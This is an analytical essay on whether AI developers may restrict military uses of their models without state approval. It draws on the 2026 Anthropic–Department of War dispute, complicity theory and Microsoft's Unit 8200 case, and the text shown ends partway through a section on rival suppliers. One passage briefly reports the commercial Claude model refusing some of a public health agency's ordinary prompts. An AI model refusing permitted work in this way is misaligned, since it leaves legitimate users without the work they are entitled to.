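# The case for AI developers restricting military uses without waiting for state approval

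## What a developer's limit on military use is, and how one was tested in 2026

Defence and intelligence agencies now use general-purpose AI models, the kind that answer questions and write computer code, to analyse intelligence, plan campaigns and run cyber operations. They buy these models from the same companies that sell them to offices. A developer is a company that trains such a model and sets the terms on which others may use it. Some developers forbid certain military uses although no law requires them to. Such a restriction is a developer-side limit, and it is contentious because decisions about war ordinarily belong to governments.

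The best documented case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). Anthropic would not let the Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused, the Department excluded the company from defence procurement.

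### Four forms of limit

The simplest limit is a refusal to sell. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Refusing one's own government seems to be rarer. In the interviews for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), one interviewee would probably refuse to build things "of a uniquely military capability", but nobody called the ethics of military use an absolute deal breaker, and most said their firms would accept any use the Department required.

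A developer can also sell its model with conditions attached. These are set out in a usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic's policy for defence customers was looser than its commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two cases that Anthropic brought against the government. In January 2026 the Department could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but not for the two purposes in dispute. Anthropic could rely only on the contract to uphold those two bans, because it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Department typed into the model.

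A third way for a developer to limit use is to train the model to refuse certain requests, whatever the contract allows. Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court decision in the company's other case. It also trains the commercial Claude models on a written "constitution" of general principles. Anthropic told TIME magazine that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", a remark quoted in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). The difference had practical effects in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. The model refused some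 of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

The fourth form is the technical design of the deployment, meaning where the model runs and who can watch or interrupt it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the clearest example. OpenAI accepted a contract for "all lawful purposes", but it runs its models for the Department only on cloud servers, never on devices in the field. It also operates and can update its own filters, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the Department's staff. The company is confident that running models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, because such a weapon would need the model on board. This is OpenAI's own judgement of a contract it has published only in extracts.

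These forms are easy to confuse, and the two courts described Anthropic's practice differently. The District Court described the limits on the Department as purely contractual. The D.C. Circuit's majority stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Both descriptions can be true, because Claude has trained refusals and the two bans in dispute were contract terms. The judges disagreed about whether a customer who knows of the refusals has reason to worry about the bans.

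### The dispute up to 6 March 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to build prototypes. In announcing it, the company listed its "strict usage policies" among the things that made Claude suitable for the work. Brianna Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a comment for the University of Oxford, that the administration originally accepted the restrictions. It had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force, after eighteen months of vetting.

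The dispute began in the autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to the Department's whole workforce. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended this demand from one supplier to all of them. In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The Department, he wrote, must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". To speed up adoption, he also required suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board"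 that could waive any requirement not laid down in statute. He told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

An "any lawful use" clause still limits the military, but it replaces the supplier's list of forbidden uses with the law, so a great deal depends on who interprets the law. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* that the Department conducts its own legal reviews. They worry about an executive branch that judges its own compliance, but they do not want AI companies to have the last word either.

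Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department, traded emails and draft contract language through the winter. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei made his case in a long essay and an interview with the New York Times, and Hegseth said the Department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

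The two men met on 24 February. The only detailed account in the court record comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a product endangers national security systems, and it excludes the product's maker from defence procurement. AP's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company's AI* (2026) reported the deadline the same day and described Anthropic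 as the last of its peers not to supply the Department's new internal network.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable, and to mass domestic surveillance because it violates fundamental rights. A better model could remove only the first objection. Amodei acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and offered joint research to make the models more reliable. Dorsey and her colleagues think this position is too weak, since it treats machines choosing human targets as a problem that engineering might fix. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, and Rosen observes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's rules out the mass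 surveillance of foreigners.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months for the Department of War and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. It covered only procurements that involve national security systems, which was narrower than his announcement had suggested. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The Department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days. The District Court dates that order to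 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court dates it to 6 March. The Department relied on two procurement statutes. The District Court has since ruled for Anthropic under one, and the D.C. Circuit has ruled for the government under the other.

### A ban on a kind of use, or a veto over operations

In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic denied this, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company's concerns related to "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

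A category limit bans a kind of use in advance, such as use in fully autonomous weapons. The customer knows about the limit before signing and can plan around it. An operation-level veto, by contrast, lets a supplier allow or block a particular military operation. A company with such a veto would be part of the chain of command and could change its mind in the middle of a war. Anthropic says it has never wanted one, and the case for category limits does not depend on one.

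The government offered two pieces of evidence that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving military operations. First, Michael wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that the company had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the Department that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Second, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to a software vendor. Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The District Court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The D.C. Circuit majority took the second episode more seriously. It saw a dispute over what the contract allowed,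 which left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

The charge of a general veto looks weak on this record, but the two episodes show how a category limit can become more like one. A developer that grants exceptions by telephone is deciding about particular operations, even if only to permit what the contract forbids. Somebody also has to judge whether a given mission falls under the ban, because "mass" surveillance has no obvious threshold and a weapon may be autonomous in one mode and not in another. A category limit avoids operational control only to the extent that its terms are definite and the customer applies them without calling the developer.

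### What the arguments have to justify

"Without waiting for state approval" can mean three things, some easier to defend than others. First, a developer may set a limit before any law exists, in which case it contradicts nobody. This is often the situation with military AI. Dorsey and colleagues note that international humanitarian law does not explicitly ban autonomous weapons, and Rosen explains that the American rule requiring rigorous testing of such weapons is an internal directive of the Department, not a statute.

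A developer may also set its terms without asking for state approval, as any vendor does, and the government can then accept them or go elsewhere. Anthropic did roughly this in July 2025, and the government accepted its terms.

A developer may also act against the government's stated wish, as Anthropic did from the autumn of 2025, and unmistakably after 24 February. Arguments for developer-side limits must justify this kind of action, since a defence that works only while the government is silent fails as soon as an official objects. However, a stated wish is not a legal command. Hegseth's memorandum bound his own officials, and no law obliged Anthropic to accept the new clause. If he had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to disobey an order, which requires a much stronger justification than turning down a contract.

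Saying that a developer may set limits is also different from saying that it must, and the two sides partly agree on the first claim. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Yet Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Anthropic called the choice of contractors the Department's prerogative and offered to help it move to another supplier. The dispute is over whether a developer may sell to the military and keep conditions on lawful uses. Thayer objects that a supplier who does this leaves the military uncertain about a tool on which its missions depend.

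The claim that a developer must set limits is stronger than the claim that it may. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) defends a related view, that companies building AI for civilian purposes have moral obligations concerning its use in conflict. If that is right, a developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause with no other safeguard may be failing in a duty, whereas on the weaker claim it has only made a different business decision.

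Anthropic's statements contain versions of three of the four main arguments. Amodei wrote that the company would not knowingly provide a product that puts soldiers and civilians at risk, that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, and that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its own models. Anthropic did not make the fourth argument, that states are too absorbed in rivalry to attend to global dangers. Amodei opened the refusal of 26 February by declaring a belief in using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries".

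1. A developer that knowingly supplies a model for a wrongful military use shares responsibility for the wrong, and so must withhold the model from that use.
2. States judge military AI chiefly by whether it keeps them ahead of their adversaries and neglect global catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a worldwide scale, so developers should set limits with that risk in view.
3. Rules for a new military technology arrive well after its first use, and until they do, developers should supply the limits that the law lacks.
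4. Developers know better than their military customers where their own models fail, and should therefore rule out the uses for which those models are unfit.

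## The complicity argument: a supplier shares in the wrongs it helps with

A person who helps somebody else do wrong usually bears some of the blame, even without wanting the wrong to happen. The complicity argument applies this ordinary idea to AI developers and their military customers. It has five premises:

1. Some military uses of AI models are wrong.
2. A developer that supplies a model for such a use contributes to the wrong.
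3. The developer knows this, or should know it.
4. Knowingly contributing to a wrong is itself wrong.
5. A government's permission does not make the contribution acceptable.

If all five are true, a developer has a duty to withhold its model from those uses, whatever the law permits. Hardly anyone disputes that some military uses are wrong. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, and the Department of War says it complies with that law. People disagree about how much a supplier of general-purpose software contributes to such wrongs, how much it ought to know about them, and whether a state that authorises an act takes over responsibility for it.

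### Taking part without making a difference

One influential account of why it is wrong to help with a wrong comes from Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity*, which Pauer-Studer sets out and criticises in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018). Kutz holds that people answer for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". He uses the example of a picnic for which one friend buys the wine and another the cheese. Neither purchase amounts to a picnic, but each friend shops with the picnic in mind and can afterwards say "we did it". Kutz calls an individual's intention to do a part of something collective a participatory intention.

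*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, where no single airman's part changed the number of dead. The airmen still have a moral connection to the firestorm that somebody at home in Iowa lacks, and there would be something wrong with an airman who shrugged it off because the death toll would have been the same without him.

On this account, an AI developer that has joined in a wrong cannot clear itself by showing that the operation would have gone ahead without its model, or with a competitor's. Kutz discusses two similar cases that bear on whether a company joins in a wrong by selling software. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large firm and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer's constant dealings with the firm are enough to make the engineer complicit. In the second,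 Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that is funded by the Defense Department and will probably end up in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of her funder's larger project.

A developer with a defence contract closely resembles Miriam, and if anything is closer to the military, since it deals directly with the ministry and may build a special version of its model for it. But Miriam joins a weapons research project, not some later massacre. Similarly, a developer that signs a defence contract plausibly takes part in the defence of a country, but a further argument is needed to show that it takes part in a particular unlawful strike. Whether it does depends on how one describes the group's action, and Pauer-Studer observes that people who expect blame tend to choose a flattering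 description.

Kutz thinks that such denials are psychologically hard to keep up. Pauer-Studer doubts this, because some people rationalise without strain. She proposes testing instead whether a person's account of their own role is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution they contribute to. She designed this test for individuals inside organisations, but it may suit companies even better, since a company has contracts and job descriptions but arguably no psychology. A developer whose security-cleared engineers work alongside military staff, as OpenAI's do, could not coherently describe itself as a distant maker of office software.

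Critics have proposed both widening and narrowing Kutz's principle. Lawson (2013) wants to widen it, so that people are to blame for collective harms in which they knowingly participate, whatever they intend. Almost any supplier that follows the news would know enough to be covered. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013), by contrast, defends the requirement of a causal link. It argues that when we hold people to account for an event, we assume that their actions help explain why it happened, and that without this assumption it is hard to see what blame would be for. On this view, a developer whose model did not help bring about a strike would share no responsibility for it, even if the developer had signed the contract willingly.

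### Grading the contribution

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, keep the causal requirement but loosen it. An accomplice must do something that causes, or could have caused, another person's wrong. A back-up assassin who never fires is complicit on this view, because the first assassin might have missed. Lepora and Goodin also require less intention than Kutz does. Knowingly contributing is enough, even if the accomplice doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims or act jointly with the wrongdoer. People who plan and carry out the wrong together are co-principals, which they consider worse than being accomplices.

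This makes it easier to be complicit, but the degree of blame varies widely. Lepora and Goodin say it depends on four factors. The badness factor is how bad the wrong is. The responsibility factor depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, and knew, or could and should have known, both that the act might contribute and that the thing it contributed to was wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, the accomplice is not to blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not at fault. The contribution factor covers, among other things, how central the help was and how close it was to the wrong in the chain of causes. The shared purpose factor is how far the accomplice wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

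A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the relation between the factors in arithmetic form, where CB is the blame for complicity:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

Suppose that badness runs from 0 to 10 and the other factors from 0 to 1. An air force carries out an unlawful strike that kills many civilians, so BF is 10. In one version of the story, a chat model had scheduled deliveries of fuel and spare parts to the air base. In another, a chat model had picked the target out of a pile of intelligence reports. Both developers sold their models freely, and neither wanted civilians to die. The logistics developer could have foreseen that its customer would carry out strikes, though not so easily that this one would be unlawful, and staff could have scheduled the deliveries by hand. The other developer knew that the customer would use its model to choose targets and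 that the model made mistakes. Invented but reasonable scores might look like this:

| Factor | Logistics model | Target-selection model |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong (BF) | 10 | 10 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0 |
| Blame (CB) | 0.25 | 5.4 |

The second developer bears more than twenty times as much blame as the first for the same deaths. If it had fully shared the air force's purpose, its score would rise by 0.9, to 6.3. If the strike had been justified, BF and SP would both be zero and neither developer would be to blame.

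Under the same formula, a ban in a contract can reduce a developer's blame without preventing any harm. Suppose the second developer had forbidden the air force to select targets with its model, and the air force secretly did so anyway. The contribution is still 0.6, but the developer could hardly have known about the use, so RF might fall to 0.1 and the blame to 0.6, a ninth of what it was. This is one reason to be a little suspicious of usage policies that nobody checks. If the developer learns of the breach and keeps supplying the model, RF returns to its earlier value.

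The second half of the formula includes neither badness nor contribution, so a person who contributed nothing but shared the wrongdoer's purpose would get a positive score. Lepora and Goodin do not regard non-contributors as accomplices, so one has to establish that somebody contributed before applying the formula. It also leaves open whether blame adds up over many wrongs. If it does, the developer of a logistics model that lay behind 22 unlawful strikes would get a score of 5.5, slightly more than the score for the target-selection model's part in one strike. This is a realistic worry for a product as widely used as a chat model, though it may be a reason to distrust adding the scores.

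### What the law asks of a helper

In English and American criminal law, someone who aids and abets a crime is liable for the crime itself. Almost any help or encouragement can qualify, even giving a burglar spare tools that he never needs. The law therefore limits liability mainly through the helper's state of mind, but the state of mind required varies. Under the prevailing American rule, the helper must mean to promote the crime. English law traditionally required only that the helper know the act would tend to assist it. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which covers war crimes, requires that the helper act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and the court tries individuals, not companies.

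A developer that sells to a defence ministry for the money, indifferent to what follows, would thus rarely be an accomplice under the American rule, but it might be under a rule that requires only knowledge. Lepora and Goodin set their moral threshold near the traditional English position, and they hold that purpose makes an accomplice's conduct worse. So the complicity argument can condemn much conduct that American prosecutors could not prosecute.

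Civil law offers other ways to divide responsibility. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes dividing liability for harm by an AI system among the developer, those who later fine-tune the model and those who use it, according to what each contributed to the harmful behaviour. The developer's share would depend on whether it built robust safeguards or made the harm possible through its original lack of care. The paper also cites a 2019 American case in which a court let a claim against a weapon's maker proceed because its marketing had allegedly promoted unlawful, military-style uses. But the paper's method traces fault through records that investigators can obtain and interpret, and the records of a classified military deployment are among the hardest to obtain.

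The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law, but they address more directly the claim that government permission is enough to justify a sale. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing human rights and should address harms they are involved in. According to the official commentary, this responsibility applies whether or not states are able and willing to meet their own obligations, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. A developer that accepts the Principles cannot defend a sale simply by pointing out that a government approved it.

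The Principles do not list the military uses that violate human rights, so the company must make that difficult judgement itself. They do, however, distinguish between degrees of involvement. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, for instance, describes a programme that follows the Principles to identify harms that the company may "cause, contribute to, or be directly linked with". A supplier can be directly linked to an abuse through a customer without having contributed to it. Under the Principles, the supplier should then use whatever influence it has over that customer and, if this fails, consider ending the relationship.

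### How far a general-purpose model is from a strike

An AI developer might compare itself to the maker of a hammer, whom nobody holds responsible for a murder committed with it. Daniel Trusilo and David Danks discuss this comparison in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, and they think responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, not only on what the person intended. Suppose someone had built a machine that killed a stranger whenever you took ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. You would not be to blame for a death that your breathing caused, because you could not reasonably have foreseen it. But you would be to blame for throwing a rock at somebody's head, even if you refused to think about the likely result.

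Trusilo and Danks treat the military use of civilian AI as a case like the rock. Their example is a battlefield assistant, demonstrated by the American defence software company Palantir, that suggests courses of action. The assistant ran on a tuned version of a language model from EleutherAI, which had published the model openly and, as far as anyone knows, had not designed it for war. Since everyone in the industry knows that civilian models get reused in this way, even civilian developers bear some initial responsibility for uses in conflict. They can reduce that responsibility by testing what their models could do in a conflict, putting digital watermarks in the models' weights, and monitoring and reporting conflict-related uses.

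Trusilo and Danks deliberately leave out developers who design systems for security purposes. A developer that sells directly to a defence ministry is even less able to claim that it could not have foreseen military use. But the complicity argument requires that the developer could foresee wrongful use, and most of what armies do with office software is not wrong. The developer needs a more specific reason to expect a wrongful use, such as the customer's record or a request to remove a ban on that use.

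Engineers can misjudge their distance from a harm. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) describes earlier research by David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that software engineers saw the ethical consequences of their work as many steps down the "AI supply chain", and so as somebody else's concern. When engineers did notice a problem nearby, they often lacked the power to act on it. These findings suggest that a company can contribute quite a lot to a harm even when everybody in it feels remote from that harm, though they don't show that the engineers were wrong about the distance.

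A supplier's remoteness from the wrong greatly weakens the objection to supplying a model for payroll or spare parts, but barely weakens the objection to supplying one that picks targets. The complicity argument therefore fits bans on particular categories of use better than it fits a refusal to deal with the military at all.

### When the state has authorised the use

A supplier may accept all of this and reply that the state is responsible because it makes the decision, and that the supplier does its duty by dealing with a lawful authority. It may add that governments have legal advisers, intelligence and a chain of command, which a software company lacks, and that no army could function if every supplier second-guessed every mission.

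Whether this works depends on whether the authority justifies the act or only excuses the people who carry it out. If it justifies the act, no wrong takes place and the supplier has nothing to be complicit in. For example, a killing that would be murder in peacetime may be permissible in a just war. But if it only excuses the people who act, such as soldiers who obey an order they have no chance to examine, the excuse does not cover the supplier. An accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, and someone else's excuse does not make the wrong less bad. Lepora and Goodin give the example of Sam, who forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because only Jim acts under duress.

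Official approval also does not prove that an act is justified. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers in the US Justice Department wrote memoranda that stripped many detainees of legal protection against torture, and the Department later repudiated the memoranda. A contractor who had relied on these government opinions would still have been helping with torture.

In a more recent example, the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's supply chain designation. Dorsey and colleagues regard the attack as a plain violation of the international ban on the use of force, and they cite a Wall Street Journal report that Claude allegedly played a role in the strikes. Neither of Anthropic's two limits forbids helping to plan a strike in an unlawful war. If Dorsey and colleagues are right about the law and the newspaper is right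 about the facts, then under the complicity argument this use of Claude was wrong, though Anthropic had never tried to prevent it. Developers who accept the argument would also have to judge whether whole wars are lawful, which is much harder than judging whether a weapon is autonomous.

Deference to the state seems most reasonable when a supplier lacks the facts to judge for itself. Lepora and Goodin hold accomplices responsible only for what they could and should have known, and a company without access to secret intelligence often cannot know that an operation is wrong. A government's legal review is then decent evidence that the operation is not wrong, depending on the quality of the review. International law requires many states to check that new weapons comply with the law before using them, but Dorsey and colleagues note that only some states do so, with varying rigour. Government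 permission therefore lowers a supplier's responsibility when the facts are obscure and the review is serious, but much less when the wrong has been publicly reported.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft had to apply these distinctions to a military customer during a war. It was mainly providing cloud storage, although the services it eventually withdrew included AI. On 6 August the Guardian, working with Israeli journalists, reported that Unit 8200, an elite Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit reportedly started in 2022 because its own servers could not hold the calls of an entire population. By July 2025, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were reportedly stored on Microsoft's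 servers in the Netherlands. Intelligence from the calls reportedly helped the military plan bombing, according to Arab News' *Microsoft terminates Israel’s access to technology it used for mass surveillance*.

Microsoft's standard terms of service already prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could identify the wrong without a theory of just war. Microsoft (2025) repeated this prohibition on 15 August, when it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September the company's president announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

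Microsoft promises its customers privacy, so the investigators looked only at the company's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and not at the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking that promise.

On Lepora and Goodin's standard of "could and should have known", Microsoft was probably partly responsible even before August 2025. In May, after an earlier review, it had said that it believed it had kept to its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. Its promise of privacy is a reasonable ground for not reading a customer's files, but the evidence it found in September came from records it already held, and it looked for that evidence only after a newspaper told it what to look for. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a commentary from the Institute for Human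 Rights and Business, observes that outside journalism and the legal review that followed prompted the withdrawal, rather than criticism from Microsoft's own staff. After 6 August Microsoft could no longer claim ignorance, and continuing without an inquiry would have been much harder to defend.

Microsoft's withdrawal was narrow. The company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation, and it helps to protect Israel against cyberattacks. IHRB thinks this other business can continue unless it risks complicity in international crimes, while Amnesty International asked Microsoft to examine all its Israeli contracts. The formula partly supports both positions. It gives no reason to end a contract that contributes to no wrong, but Microsoft can hardly know which contracts those are without examining them. Translation, for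 example, is harmless in a ministry's press office but can do harm if it helps the unit listening to a population's calls to understand them.

The practical effect of the withdrawal may have been small. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the Guardian's finding that Unit 8200 seemed to have moved the data abroad within days of the first report, and sources said it was headed for Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials told the press that the military had lost no operational capability. The case illustrates the disagreement about causes. On Kutz's view, it was enough that Microsoft stopped taking part, but someone who cares only about the difference an action makes might conclude that Microsoft had achieved very little.

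### When refusing does harm

Refusing to help can also harm people. In the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency technical help to rescue hostages, beyond the terms of its normal contracts. It approved some requests and denied others, and it says it weighed the hostages' lives against the privacy and other rights of civilians in Gaza. Microsoft could have been partly responsible for serious harm either way, by denying a request that would have led to a hostage or by approving one that exposed innocent families.

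The same is true of targeting, at least in principle. If a model can tell a family home from a command post better than a tired analyst can, it could save civilians in a war that will happen anyway. More people might die if a developer withholds that model to avoid being involved in killing.

Lepora and Goodin argue, drawing partly on experience of emergency medicine in conflict zones, that complicity is always wrong in itself but can still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. An aid agency that feeds a warlord's men in order to reach starving villagers contributes to wrongdoing and may be right to do so. On their theory, a developer has a reason not to contribute to wrongdoing, but other reasons can outweigh it. The developer must refuse only if the wrong it would help with is worse than the harm its refusal would do.

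Whether a developer that refuses shares responsibility for that harm may depend on whether it was already supplying the military. Many people think that failing to help is less serious than helping to kill, and a company that never offered its model to the military has at most failed to help. Withdrawing a service that people already depend on can look more like doing harm than allowing it, because they have planned around having it. Berger urges technology companies to be extremely cautious before they cut off a security agency that stores its data with them, and fears that they might end lawful and justified programmes. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company thinking of ending a relationship should also consider the harm to human rights that doing so could cause.

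Some of this harm is hard to predict. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, from an American news site, reports that Microsoft's restrictions, which were meant to counter mass surveillance, are complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October attacks. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors want to use against him. A developer can reduce this risk by announcing its limits before the customer signs and by allowing time for a handover if it withdraws.

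### A reason to stay out of it

The complicity argument concerns the developer's own conduct, which limits what it can justify. Someone who refuses to drive the getaway car has done what the duty requires, but gains no say in how the others rob the bank. Smith claimed no more than this for Microsoft, which he said was "not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to offer its customers. Microsoft did not order the Israeli military to stop listening to phone calls, and a company with no public mandate would have needed a very different argument to do so.

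Selling to a military on conditions is more complicated than refusing to sell, because the developer stays involved. The complicity argument supports such conditions as long as they specify what the developer will not help with and the customer is free to decline the offer. It also supports broader conditions than Anthropic's, whose surveillance ban covered only Americans. Microsoft says it applies its own surveillance ban in every country, which is more consistent because complicity in a wrong is no better when the victim is a foreigner rather than a citizen.

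The complicity argument counts against giving a developer a veto over individual operations. A developer that approves missions one by one learns what each is for and takes part in planning it. This increases both its responsibility and its contribution, and therefore its share of the blame for any approved mission that turns out to be a crime.

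## The objection that another company will supply it anyway

A developer that refuses to take part in a wrong does not necessarily prevent it. Hegseth relied on this point in February when he reminded Amodei that the Department had other vendors. The objection is that if a rival supplies the same capability for the same use, at about the same time and on terms that are no stricter, the use goes ahead anyway and the first developer's refusal changes only who profits.

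The objection depends on a claim about the market, that another supplier will quickly provide everything the first one refused to. It also depends on a moral premise, that a developer has no reason to refuse when refusing changes no outcome. In 2026, substitution was quicker than some insiders expected, but it is much less clear that it was complete.

### How likely one refusal is to matter

Suppose that n developers could all do the job and that each independently refuses with probability p. The military goes without only if every one of them refuses, which has probability pⁿ. With five developers and p at 0.8, this is about 0.33, so the military gets its model about two times out of three even though each developer would probably refuse. For a 90 per cent chance that the military goes without, each developer would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.98.

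For a single developer deciding what to do, the relevant probability is pⁿ⁻¹, because its own refusal is decisive only if all the others refuse too.

| Each developer's chance of refusing | Chance that all five refuse | Chance that the other four refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

If four other firms could supply the use and each independently has a 0.8 probability of refusing, a developer's own refusal has a 41 per cent chance of deciding whether the use is stopped, so it can make a difference. If that probability is 0.2, the chance falls to about one in 600. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how likely the other firms are to refuse.

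Other companies seem quite willing to supply the military. The best evidence from before the dispute is *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis that Andrew Bowne finished in February 2023. No interviewee treated military ethics as an absolute deal breaker. Several of the 15 interviewees, all at start-ups, said their firms would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use even with a human in control, but they were in the minority. Some interviewees saw ethics partly as a business matter, because they feared losing commercial customers if their AI helped to kill people. Bowne was serving in the US armed forces, so in a sense the interviewees were talking to the customer, and firms that agree to such a study are probably friendlier to defence work than average. Even allowing for this, p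 looks well below 0.5 for most military uses.

The developers' decisions also affect one another. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the Department sped up its talks with OpenAI and Google as Anthropic held out in February. Anthropic's refusal had made the other companies more valuable to the Department. One company's acceptance can also encourage others to accept. When Google's staff objected to its Pentagon contract in the spring, Fortune (2026) observed that the company could reply that others had accepted such terms and that refusing could bring serious legal and business risks. The second reply looked stronger by September, when a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

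### What the rivals signed

Elon Musk's company xAI was the first to accept the "all lawful use" clause for classified systems. By 23 February it had agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, on those terms. Until then, Claude had been the only model available on those systems. xAI has said little in public about safeguards.

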